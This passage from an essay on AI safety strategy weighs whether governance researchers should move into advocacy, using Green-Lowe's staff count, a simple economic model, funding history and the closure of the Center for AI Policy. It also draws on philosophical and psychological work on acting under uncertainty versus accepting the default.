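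Some of the hostility Elmore met may have been a response to her tone. One commenter found that, over about two years, forum users had on average given her posts on AI significant approval, though the sharper ones tended to do worse. In the same discussion, Elmore accused a critic of threatening not to care about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Another reader replied that the critic had worked on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress and that she should consider hiring him.

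Elmore answered that younger and less involved readers like the idea of a pause, while the resistance comes from the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area. If she is right, forum votes would do little to reassure someone whose next job depends on that community.

Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, which prompted Elmore's "Sellout" comment, was much more conventional. He had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he would help to design the character of the company's AI, Claude, and the document that sets out how it should behave. He thought his background in philosophy especially suited him to this work. He also wanted to see at first hand the industry he had been writing about. He was not sure the decision was right, largely because he might do more valuable work elsewhere.

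Carlsmith discussed the objections at length. One was that a good set of instructions may achieve little if the main danger is that AI systems will disobey them. Another was that Anthropic might do more harm than good by speeding up the race. He thought it did more good on balance, but he was less sure than he would like to be. Some people think safety advocates should restrain the labs from outside, and he replied that a lab can also help, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger. He had arranged to write freely about AI, needing Anthropic's approval only when he wrote about his work there.

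He said his new employer had a serious chance of causing, or playing an important role in, human extinction or disempowerment. When a reader asked why he would accept shares in it, he said he would take them for now and keep thinking about it. He wanted money to donate, but also for security, for his family and perhaps for children.

Elmore told Shapira that Carlsmith had given every reason not to take the job at Anthropic and then taken it anyway, which she did not consider morally serious. She guessed that he found the chance to help make Claude too exciting to miss, and that he gave in because nobody would punish him for it. She also thought that hiring someone so beloved had reassured Anthropic employees about their own decision to work there.

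She is right that listing an objection doesn't answer it, and Carlsmith says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety experts. But he did answer several other objections. Her guess about his motives is also compatible with his stated reasons, since a job designing an AI's values could both excite a philosopher and be where he is most useful. His move to Anthropic is weak evidence that strategy researchers prefer study to action, because he left a research post partly to find out how his ideas would work in practice.

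An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion doubted that owning shares had much effect on their judgement. They worried more about the influence of their social environment, their stable, high-status job and their reluctance to hurt people's feelings. Researchers outside the labs and people who work for campaign groups face much the same pressures.

### Whether good researchers should become advocates

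Even if the field needs more advocates, its present researchers may not be the right people for the job. Economists say that someone has a "comparative advantage" in a task if they give up less to do it than others would. Suppose Ana can write four useful papers in a year or win over two lawmakers, while Ben can write one paper or win over two lawmakers. They are equally good lobbyists, but Ben has the comparative advantage in lobbying because he gives up one paper to do it and Ana gives up four. If winning over a lawmaker is worth as much as one paper, Ben should lobby and Ana should write. If it is worth three papers, both should lobby.

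Green-Lowe thinks the need for advocates is great enough that as many academic researchers as possible should switch to advocacy. He says that on a building site with five surveyors and one carpenter, one of the surveyors should retrain as a carpenter, even if he is a brilliant surveyor. But Green-Lowe also thinks good advocates are typically extroverts, and if he is right, many of the researchers he wants to retrain will make poor lobbyists. He says an average of four hours' training can teach people to avoid sounding partisan, but learning to win a senator's trust is presumably much harder.

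His own experience is a good argument for hiring specialists in politics. He has degrees in political science and law and once interned for a senator, yet he hired people with at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill and regularly followed their advice. He also thinks that researchers who lobby for a few hours a week get too little practice to refine their pitch. This suggests funders would do better to recruit from politics than to send researchers to lobby in their spare time.

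Recruiting from politics takes money and time. Green-Lowe needed all of 2024 to hire a team of ten, because his budget was small and uncertain. Experienced lobbyists often have families and mortgages, he says, and hesitate to join a group that may soon run out of money. He recommends multi-year grants and professional recruiters, who charge about 20 per cent of a new employee's salary.

### Newer routes into advocacy

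MATS has begun to train people to build organisations as well as do research. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a new track for founders and field-builders within a ten-week programme. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* says there are more promising ideas than general managers to champion them. The work includes headhunting and helping research reach more people. This builds the movement by adding staff and organisations to the field, not by organising voters or lobbying a legislature, though a graduate could use the same skills to start a campaign group.

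More direct training has started on a small scale. The advocate who had found no advocacy fellowship heard from a reader whose organisation had just run its first one. It seemed to cover journalism as well as work with policymakers. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, passes on advice to build public support for broad principles and warnings against campaigning for narrow policies without considering the effect on the field.

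80,000 Hours suggests that people without relevant experience spend a year in a job such as legislative staffing, lobbying or public relations. It notes that moving from government into advocacy is usually easier than moving back, so a future advocate may have good reason to start with a quieter job. It also says advocacy groups sometimes struggle to find great candidates. If better training makes their vacancies easier to fill, the shortage probably came largely from a lack of preparation. If well-paid, secure posts stay empty even then, temperament or reluctance is the more likely explanation.

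## Whether research takes staff and money from advocacy

In 2025, while running the Center for AI Policy, Jason Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 to 1. Critics of the field have since relied on his estimate that it has about three researchers for every advocate.

### How Green-Lowe counted

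Green-Lowe used the websites of the organisations he knew, and sometimes LinkedIn, to sort their staff by job title. He classed fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to how much of each kind of work their organisation did. He often made a snap judgement about whether someone worked on AI governance at all, and he counted some people as half-time.

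He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and anyone at an organisation that mainly recruits or raises money for the field. He also left out most researchers based in Britain, including 32 at GovAI and 32 at two other organisations. Adding those 64 would raise the ratio of researchers to advocates to almost five to one. He excluded the ten people at his own organisation because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about three to one.

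Counting people by job title is a bigger weakness, because a policy analyst who spends half her week briefing congressional staff counts as a researcher. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, which is his guess, and are half as effective at it as professional advocates. That gives roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still nearly three to one.

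Outsiders can't easily check the count, because Green-Lowe didn't publish his list. He says many groups in Washington prefer a low profile, and he didn't want a quarrel about privacy to distract from his argument. He offered to show the list to people with a good reason to see it, and said anyone could rebuild it from public sources in a few hours. No newer count of staff seems to exist. One of his former colleagues thought five to one was more realistic, but gave no figures to support that ratio.

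He also had an interest in the result. The count is part of *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts that he opened with an appeal for donations to the Center. But several of his choices made the imbalance look smaller, such as leaving out the British researchers and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI.

### Carpenters and surveyors

Green-Lowe's case for moving researchers into advocacy depends on a distinction between core work, which achieves the goal directly, and support work, which makes the core workers more effective. In another version of his building-site example, a builder has a year to put up as many houses as possible on 300 acres. With a crew of 1,000, it makes sense for one person to survey the land full-time, because a better layout helps everyone else. With a crew of two, a full-time surveyor would be absurd, because equally good surveying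 would help only one carpenter.

He thinks advocates are the carpenters of AI governance. Research can help them make a better case to Congress, but there are fewer than 60 of them, too few to use what 200 researchers produce. He concludes that the field should have more advocates than researchers.

Green-Lowe adds that work helps less with each step between it and the goal. A training run helps someone prepare for a marathon directly, but buying better shoes helps only if she then runs in them, and reading shoe reviews helps only if she then buys the right pair. In AI governance, he places lawmakers and regulators at the goal itself because they can change AI companies' incentives. Advocates are one step away, people who draft bills are two, people who comment on policy proposals are three, and most academic work is at least four. His examples include a 73-page RAND study of whether AI could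 cause human extinction, which mainly recommended further research. He thinks perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the field should draft bills or do similar work, such as polling, and very few people should do anything more abstract.

The number of steps is a poor guide to how much a piece of work achieves, as Green-Lowe partly acknowledged in reply to a reader. He wrote that the first person to work out which curable diseases doctors neglect could help a million doctors and nurses, whereas the two-hundredth study of AI risk can help only 60 advocates. The value of the work therefore also depends on how many people can use it and how much it changes what they do. The surveyor in his story only makes the building more efficient, but a surveyor who discovers that the land floods every spring saves even a small crew a wasted year. Research showing that a popular policy would do harm is valuable in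 the same way. Green-Lowe thinks such discoveries matter less in AI governance, because he considers almost any policy a major improvement on the present lack of one.

Support workers can also reasonably outnumber core workers, because the right ratio depends on how much support each core worker can use. Only pilots fly an airline's planes, but airlines employ many more mechanics, schedulers and cabin crew. The Center had two lobbyists on a staff of ten. Green-Lowe said the lobbyists needed policy experts, organisers and a communications director to support them, and that lacking some of these people had hurt the Center with Congress. He would count several of them as advocates, so he isn't contradicting himself.

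### A model of the best split

A simple formula makes the disagreement more precise. Economists often use one of this kind, called a Cobb–Douglas function, to describe two inputs that each become more useful when there is more of the other:

Output = A^a × R^(1−a)

A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and a is the weight of advocacy, a number between 0 and 1. The weight of research is 1 − a. If research has a weight of 0.75, 1 per cent more researchers will raise output by about 0.75 per cent. Under this formula, research achieves nothing without advocates, as Green-Lowe argues, but advocates also achieve nothing without research.

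Suppose that advocates and researchers cost the same and the total budget is fixed. Adding an advocate then raises output in proportion to a/A, and adding a researcher raises it in proportion to (1−a)/R. If the first number is larger, the field should move people into advocacy until the two are equal. The best split therefore has advocates as a fraction a of the staff and researchers as 1 − a. In Green-Lowe's count, researchers are 78 per cent of the total, so the present split is right if research has a weight of about 0.78.

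| Weight of research | Best ratio of researchers to advocates | Gain in output from moving to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 to 3 | 91% |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 22% |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 5% |

If research and advocacy have equal weight, the field would gain a good deal by moving about 73 researchers into advocacy. If research has a weight of 0.75, reorganising the field would achieve almost nothing, and if it has a weight of 0.9, there are already too many advocates. A ratio of 3.6 researchers to each advocate is compatible with all three weightings. Green-Lowe's rule that core workers should outnumber support workers assumes that research has a weight below one half, which he needs to show.

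Green-Lowe's best evidence for a low weight comes from his meetings with congressional offices. In December 2024 he met with at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. In April 2025 the director of a congressional district office asked him for materials explaining what a data centre is, a question that takes no new research to answer. These are a few meetings that he chose to describe, but they are good evidence that some offices lacked basic facts.

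Another of his examples suggests that both research and advocacy matter. In spring 2023, he says, warnings from well-known figures in AI alarmed Congress, but the AI safety movement wasted the opportunity because it had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a network of advocates to promote one. More lobbyists would have helped only if someone had also worked out what they should ask for.

### Retraining and other omissions

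The formula treats a researcher who moves into advocacy as equal to an experienced advocate. If she is only half as good, then with equal weights the field should move about 45 researchers, and output would rise by between 4 and 5 per cent instead of 22. If she is less than about a quarter as good, nobody should move. Green-Lowe's case for retraining therefore depends heavily on how well researchers can learn to lobby.

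The formula also treats all researchers as equally productive. Before Thomas Larsen co-founded the Center for AI Policy, he, Wasil and Jimenez wrote that the best technical safety researchers were plausibly more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the typical one. They argued that a typical researcher could therefore do more good by delaying dangerous AI, which would give the best researchers longer to work. They recommended that 40 to 60 per cent of technical safety researchers focus on "buying time", up from about 20 per cent.

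If productivity in governance research is similarly uneven, moving people out of it would reduce output by less than the formula implies. For example, if 10 of about 200 researchers each produce as much as 50 ordinary researchers, moving 73 ordinary researchers would cut the number of researchers by more than a third but research output by only about a tenth. But Larsen and colleagues were guessing at the size of the productivity gap, and "buying time" included a lot of research, such as tests that might persuade a lab to delay releasing a model. They also said they had little experience of work involving governments.

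Some research reaches officials without help from advocates. In its 2025 annual report, GovAI describes its mission as producing analysis that informs decision-makers and training people to fill shortages of expertise in institutions, especially government bodies. If this works, research has some value even without advocates, which the formula rules out. Some current researchers will also go on to become officials.

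Green-Lowe is sceptical of researchers who say that they influence policy. He suggests that they ask themselves which officials they have spoken to this month, and whether any of those officials changed their mind or promised to do something. For researchers who don't want to change jobs, he suggests that after spending four weeks on a paper, they spend another eight hours trying to get it to somebody who can act on it. This would make research more useful without changing the ratio of researchers to advocates.

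Finally, an advocate can still use a good policy proposal from three years ago, so more research is available than the number of current researchers suggests. Green-Lowe says that many policy ideas have sat in online papers for years without anyone taking them to Congress. The field could do less new research for a while and lose little, unless AI has changed so much that those ideas are out of date and somebody has to revise them first.

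### Whether the money could have gone to advocacy

Research takes money from advocacy only if the same money could have paid for either, and American tax law often prevents that. Most research groups are 501(c)(3) charities, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the law limits how much these groups may lobby and bars them from election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but gifts to it aren't deductible. Many foundations, and many of the accounts through which rich people give, can't fund these organisations or can't do so easily.

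The 2026 essay *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* gives the example of a donor with an income of $5 million who wants to give $1 million. Giving it to a charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor about $659,000. The essay recommends giving $659,000 to a lobbying organisation instead, because the donor would be no worse off. But a dollar for lobbying then costs such a donor about one and a half times as much as a dollar for research. The model above assumed equal costs. If advocates cost one and a half times as much as researchers, and the weights were equal, the best ratio would be three researchers to two advocates.

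The same essay reports that four organisations doing technical safety research or training people for the field received roughly $130 million in grants in 2025. It puts that year's lobbying spending at $310,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a prominent lobbying group, and more than $105 million for 11 large technology companies.

These comparisons are less useful than they look. Large technology companies lobby on many subjects besides AI. Official lobbying figures leave out much of what a campaign costs, such as media work and support staff, and Green-Lowe thinks the true cost is at least three to ten times the official figure. The grants went mainly to technical work, so they can't be used to update his count of governance staff. The essay reports only three policy grants among 158 from Coefficient Giving, but a reader pointed out at least five more worth over $1 million each.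 Most of the additional grants went to policy research or journalism, but at least one was for advocacy.

One of Green-Lowe's former colleagues estimated in 2025, with 90 per cent confidence, that between 1 and 15 per cent of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy. The range is wide partly because funders don't publish all their grants. Someone familiar with AI safety funding gave him a best guess of 2.5 per cent, which would be about $20 million a year if the field spends roughly $800 million, as he thought likely. Anthropic, an AI company, has since matched that yearly figure with a single $20 million gift to Public First Action, which lobbies for AI safety legislation.

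*if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* also says that big grantmakers are struggling to spend the money they have. If so, they could fund both research and advocacy, and something other than research spending limits what they give to advocates. The essay blames tax law and funders' fear for their reputations. In the discussion below it, Dickens agreed that the law puts lobbying groups at a disadvantage, but doubted that it explains much. He pointed out that advocacy groups that are charities, such as PauseAI US, are short of money too. This is a good reason to think funders' preferences matter.

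The same discussion includes the case of a lobbyist in Britain with five or six years' experience who wanted to move into AI safety but had seen only one or two suitable openings in six months to a year of looking. This is a counterexample to another possible explanation for unspent money, a shortage of advocates.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center's closure is the best-documented case of advocacy losing its funding. The Center began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. According to Green-Lowe, raising money was easy in 2024, and several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Hiring was much harder, since he needed about 80 hours to find a new employee and only about one hour to raise the money for that person's salary.

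The Center reached its full staff of ten in January 2025 and needed about $1.6 million a year. Its funding then fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and several smaller donors all turned it down. By May it had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. Green-Lowe appealed to the public but didn't raise enough. Jakub Kraus wrote in the Center's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the Center was closing after two years for lack of funding.

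The Center's supporters thought funders had been timid. Some suspected that its open talk of catastrophe and its calls for binding laws were too political for big donors. One, who worked in government relations, mentioned hostile press coverage that linked AI safety groups to their wealthy backers. Others noted that many funders have investments in AI companies, or close ties to people who do. But Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the Center and other groups that want to slow AI down, so such investments don't always deter funders.

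Some of the doubts about the Center's quality came from the former colleague who had estimated advocacy's share of funding. He wrote that the Center had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise, and that its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission. People who knew the funders told him that these were the main reasons it had lost support, and he came to give the problems more weight than he had at first. Nobody he spoke to thought the Center had done more harm than good.

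Larsen left in spring 2024, less than a year after he helped start the Center. Green-Lowe says that Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, doubted that such a small group could succeed in the time left, and wanted to use his skills in research, writing and forecasting. One reader guessed that donors had trusted Larsen and lost interest when he left. Green-Lowe agreed that donors had given his departure far too much weight. Larsen had also urged other researchers to change course and then found that advocacy didn't suit him, which is a small example of the problem with retraining.

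Competition may also have mattered. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants, wrote that he had struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but that by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. A decent organisation can then lose its funding even if no one has turned against its kind of work.

The closure is not strong evidence that research was displacing advocacy, because the funders had not refused all advocacy. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group that lobbies on present harms as well as catastrophic risks. The grant could reflect a preference for advocacy that focuses less on extinction, which is a narrower complaint, or simply a belief that Americans for Responsible Innovation was better run. One major donor told Green-Lowe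 that it considered how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He replied that the Center's proposals were less likely to pass but would do much more good. Neither he nor the donor seems to have published figures that would show who was right.

### Dickens on neglectedness

Dickens argues more broadly that advocacy is neglected, receiving little money and effort for its importance. In his 2025 report for Rethink Priorities, he looked for promising projects in advocacy because several large funders were already searching for neglected ideas in technical research, and because he thought most work on AI policy was research too. Two of his four main recommendations were to talk to policymakers about extinction risk and to write legislation.

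He relies on Green-Lowe's count for evidence on staffing. He says he made no serious attempt to estimate how much goes to research and how much to advocacy, so his report doesn't independently confirm the ratio. He had also given the Center $10,000 during its last appeal. Rethink Priorities, which wrote the report's summary, adds a quick estimate that work on putting safety ideas into practice gets less than a tenth as much money as research. That comparison includes technical research, so it is also of little use for judging the balance between research and advocacy within governance.

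In discussing animal welfare, Dickens suggests that the value of extra money may be inversely proportional to how much a cause already receives. Under the same rule, with 3.6 researchers for every advocate, the next advocate is worth more than the next researcher unless research as a whole is at least 3.6 times as important. This threshold is equivalent to the model's weight of 0.78. Many people would doubt that research is that much more important, so neglectedness is a reasonable argument for hiring some more advocates. It is a weaker argument for moving most of the field into advocacy, because the advantage shrinks with each person who moves.

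Dickens doubts that there is time for 10 or 20 years of research first. This argument is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the count. Rethink Priorities' summary cites forecasts that put the chance of transformative AI within five to ten years at 25 to 75 per cent. Dickens says that even people who expect it to take longer should want some work that produces results early, and he thinks the field has too little of it.

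This counts against slow research, but some research is quick. For Congress to have a bill it could use next year, somebody has to define which companies the bill covers, which tests they must run and what happens if they refuse. Writing such bills is one of the projects Dickens most wants to see, and many of the people who could do it are probably policy analysts, whom Green-Lowe counted as researchers.

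## Whether postponing a decision chooses the default

The main argument for holding back is that even a bill someone could draft in a month might do harm. In 2020 Muehlhauser illustrated the effect of such a risk with a hypothetical $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing, it is worth 40 units on average, or one unit per $25,000. If the chance of achieving nothing is instead 40 per cent, and there is a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is worth only 20 units on average, and each unit costs $50,000.

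Muehlhauser's foundation made long-shot grants, hoping that a few would succeed hugely. Such a funder can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but harmful grants cancel out its successes. He had run into this problem more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other fields, such as technical safety research.

The riskier grant would still do good on average. Muehlhauser could turn it down because his foundation required a minimum benefit per dollar and expected to find better uses for the money. Someone with an equally promising campaign and nothing better to do wouldn't have that reason to reject it.

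The funder could also study the grant before making it. If a study could identify every harmful case, the funder would refuse those, and the average would rise from 20 units to 40. But the opportunity may shrink during the study. The table shows what the grant is worth after a study that costs nothing and never rejects a good grant.

| Harmful cases the study catches | No value lost to delay | A third lost | Half lost |
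|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 27 | 20 |
| Half | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| None | 20 | 13 | 10 |

Acting at once is worth 20 units, so a perfect study is worth waiting for only if the delay loses less than half the value. A study that catches half the harmful cases is worth waiting for only if the delay loses less than a third. Waiting for a study that can't change the decision is never worthwhile.

### How the funder's position changed

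In 2021 Muehlhauser named a lack of "strategic clarity" as one of three bottlenecks in his grantmaking. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement, even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He warned that several people, himself included, had tried to produce more clarity without obvious success. A reader objected that hardly anyone had taken basic steps such as listing plausible goals or playing through scenarios. Muehlhauser's account would put the field's studies near the bottom row of the table, unless the reader was right, in which case nobody had yet done the studies that would show where they belonged.

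Muehlhauser advised people to build credibility for a "crunch time" when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He guessed that if it came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. His advice therefore included a rough date after which preparation would no longer be enough.

Two years later, in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), Muehlhauser said that much had changed. His ideas included licences for developing the most capable models, independent safety tests, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly in an emergency. He stressed that these were his own opinions and not the foundation's, that none had received enough scrutiny, and that they could do more harm than good.

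In the same post, Muehlhauser describes changing his mind because of new research. A year earlier, he had weakly favoured measures to boost the American industry, such as subsidies for making chips. Newer analyses led him to think, again weakly, that such measures would do harm on balance, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He said that more analysis could change his mind again. This is a good reason not to have campaigned for the subsidies in 2022. But when a measure's estimated net benefit is so close to zero that new analysis can easily change its sign, postponing the decision does little harm either. Waiting does more harm when a measure would probably do a lot of good and people hold off because they aren't certain.

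The foundation's leaders now sound much less hesitant. Berger and Oehlsen write that there are many policy levers governments "can and should use right now" to reduce catastrophic risks. They still see substantial disagreement among experts about what those levers would do, and they respond by trying different approaches and adjusting as they learn. The work they value includes proposals, such as California's SB 53, to make large developers adopt certain safety practices. Critics who quote the foundation's doubts from 2020 and 2021 are therefore criticizing a position it has largely given up.

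### The critics' argument

The critics' answer to all this caution is that people who postpone a decision choose the default, in which companies go on building more powerful AI, and are answerable for it if they could have changed it. (Accelerationists can use the same reasoning with a different default, in which patients die waiting for cures.)

William James made a classic argument of this kind in *The Will to Believe* (1896), a defence of religious faith against people who refuse to believe anything without enough evidence. He called a choice "forced" if there was no way to avoid it, unlike the choice between going out with an umbrella or without one, which you can avoid by staying at home. The choice between accepting a religious belief and doing without it is forced, because a person who suspends judgement is doing without it. James compared such a person to a man who puts off proposing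 marriage indefinitely because he isn't sure the woman will prove to be an angel, and so loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

Governments face a forced choice about whether AI development continues next month, because they will either stop it or not. Individuals can decline to campaign either for or against a pause, so their choice isn't forced. The critics are right, though, that people who abstain will still live with the result.

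James's essay gives them less help with what to do next. He defended a right to decide without proof, but did not claim that the bolder choice was correct. He thought the need to act, in science and in most human affairs, was seldom so urgent that a false belief was better than none. He called a choice trivial if the opportunity would come again or if the person could reverse the decision later. The man who waits until Tuesday to propose has probably lost nothing, so waiting amounts to choosing the default only when it lasts longer than the opportunity.

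### Responsibility for what one allows

The claim that people are answerable for a default raises the old ethical question of whether allowing harm is as bad as doing it. James Rachels argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) that the difference doesn't matter in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Hardly anyone thinks Jones behaved better than Smith.

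Philippa Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* (1984) uses two cases to support the distinction between causing a death and allowing one. In Foot's judgement, it is permissible for rescuers hurrying to save five people to drive past one person who also needs help, but not to drive over someone trapped on the road, although one person dies and five survive in both cases. One can accept both this judgement and Rachels's view of Jones, because allowing a death can be as wicked as causing one when rescue is easy, and the distinction can still matter when the only way to rescue some people is to harm others.

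The critics' best support comes from Peter Singer, who argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that people ought to prevent very bad things whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. This duty applies no matter who caused the danger, but only to people who can prevent it and know how. Jones knew that lifting the boy's head out of the water would save him. A researcher who is sincerely unsure whether a policy would help is more like a passer-by at a road accident who doesn't know whether moving the injured driver will save him or break his neck. Leaving the driver where he is may be right, but the passer-by should at least call an ambulance, and if none is coming, he'll have to decide whether to move the driver.

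Some people also bear more responsibility for the default than others. In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn imagined someone in charge of a train that is running automatically to the rescue of five people, with one person trapped on the track ahead. If he doesn't brake because he wants the train to get through, Quinn counts this as doing harm, even though he does nothing. On this view, an executive who lets a dangerous training run continue because the company wants the model is in a much worse moral position than a policy analyst who hasn't joined a protest.

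Neither view on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it justifies acting regardless of the likely effect. Someone who sees no difference must compare outcomes and count the damage from a failed intervention in full. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse has an additional reason to avoid an intervention that might backfire.

### Experiments on omission bias

Psychologists have also studied whether people prefer harmful inaction to less harmful action, a tendency they call omission bias. In the best-known experiments, described in *Reluctance to vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked participants to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants then stated the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

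Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine death rate below 10. Most participants set their limit well below 9, and these participants' limits averaged about 5, so they would typically have refused a vaccine that killed six children to save ten. Some explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine but not for deaths from the flu.

Another result bears more directly on calls for research. Participants became even more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the vaccine was dangerous only to children in a particular risk group, although its average danger was the same and no test could show which children were in the group. It is normally sensible to get such information before acting, but here the lack of it put people off even though nobody could get it.

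Later evidence for omission bias in vaccination is mixed. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003) that the earlier questions had exaggerated it. When they made the vaccine and the disease equally risky, a clear majority of students and other adults chose to vaccinate. Expected regret seemed to matter more than a general preference for doing nothing, and it pushed some people towards vaccination. A meta-analysis of 21 samples by Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), found a moderate average effect. The effect was stronger when people judged blame and morality than when they made decisions, and the meta-analysis found some signs that journals had favoured positive results.

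Strategy researchers may well have some omission bias, but these experiments can't show how much, or whether activists have the opposite bias. Muehlhauser's grant arithmetic gives 100 units of harm the same weight as 100 units of benefit, so it doesn't show omission bias. It would be clearer evidence of the bias if a researcher turned down the 20-unit grant with no better use for the money, or kept asking for information that no available study could provide.

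### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect an unreasoned attachment to how things are. Their main subject was human intelligence. They suggested asking anyone who thinks raising it would be bad whether lowering it would be good. A person who objects to both changes has to explain why the present level is about right. If there is no good explanation, Bostrom and Ord say, we have reason to suspect bias. A good explanation might be that the harm done in moving to a better level would outweigh the benefit.

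This applies most obviously to the pace of AI development. Some people oppose slowing it down and would also oppose a government programme to speed it up. They need to explain why the pace that commercial competition has produced is close to the best one. It isn't enough to say that the effects of a change are unknown, because the effects of the present pace are unknown too.

The test works less well on someone with real sign uncertainty, who says only that either change might be bad, not that both would be. The sensible reply is to ask for probabilities, which leads back to Muehlhauser's arithmetic.

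Doing nothing doesn't keep the pace of AI development constant. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. Bostrom and Ord have a second version of their test for changes that nobody chose. Applied to AI, it goes roughly like this. Suppose that in 2025 a government had proposed to double the pace of progress at the leading labs. Many people who opposed slowing AI down would have opposed that too. The pace has since doubled at one lab without any such decision, so they should explain why they wouldn't now go back to the old one. Rivals may have sped up too, and enforcing a slower pace could be costly or dangerous. Those are specific reasons that other people can examine, but general caution isn't.

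### When the default is terrible

The value of an action is the difference it makes to the default, so a terrible default is not enough to justify acting, though critics sometimes speak as if it were. If there is a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, and an action is equally likely to raise or lower that chance by five percentage points, its expected benefit is zero, just as it would be if the chance were 10 per cent.

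This changes when the danger is nearly certain. At a risk of 98 per cent, the same action could still lower the risk by five points but could raise it by at most two. With even odds, the expected result is a fall of 1.5 points, so the action is now worth taking. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain can therefore favour a gamble that a more hopeful person rejects, and both can be reasoning correctly.

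The assumed five-point improvement is a weak spot in the argument. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 90 to 85 per cent raises the chance of survival by half, from 10 per cent to 15, while cutting it from 98 to 93 per cent more than triples that chance, from 2 per cent to 7. Someone who puts the risk at 98 per cent should wonder why one action would help so much. If instead the action were equally likely to raise or lower the chance of survival by half, the expected benefit would be zero at both levels of risk. The downside may also be larger than the calculation allows, since an action that can't make a catastrophe much more likely can still bring it forward by several years.

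Few of the people the critics accuse think the risk is close to 98 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt had put it at roughly 35 per cent, so by his estimate it could still rise a great deal.

*Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) offers a better reason for discounting the downside. Grace thinks the stakes of regulating too much are "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little, and that bad government regulation very often just causes an unintended slowdown. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. She compares worrying about that now to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you never get warm again.

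If Grace is right about the size of the harms, sign uncertainty hardly matters. With a 20 per cent chance of doing one unit of harm instead of 100, Muehlhauser's second grant would be worth 39.8 units, almost as much as the first. But besides too much delay, Muehlhauser worried that strict rules in the United States and Europe would move AI development to less careful countries, which could make the catastrophe more likely. That harm is on the same scale as the benefit, and Grace's phrase "very often" allows for some such exceptions.

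In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes how an action can also destroy a backup plan. He thinks the best outcome is a global pause lasting decades. If that fails, he hopes the AI companies most concerned about safety will be ahead of their rivals and will use their lead for safety research at the last moment. He complains that some people would sacrifice this backup plan for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause, or for none. For instance, they want careful companies to stop even if everyone else keeps racing, and concerned employees to quit.

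Suppose, for illustration, that the backup plan offers a 10 per cent chance of survival. If a company stopped alone, and this halved that chance but added one percentage point to the chance of a successful global pause, it would lower the overall chance of survival by about four points. Stopping would be worth doing if it added six points to the chance of a pause. People who agree that the default is dreadful can still disagree about stopping alone because they differ on how much it would influence governments and competitors.

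### Green-Lowe's answer

Green-Lowe accepts that an action needs to improve on the default, and he thinks several policies clearly do. His basic proposal would require a company to check with someone else before it releases a billion-dollar model, such as an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, or a safety researcher whom the law protects from retaliation. He argues that by 2025, anyone who still doubted AI safety rules had to name a specific cost that might outweigh the benefit.

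He also estimates that the policies his organisation supported would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion, less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue. He compares these costs with the benefit of a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion even if a life is worth only $1 million.

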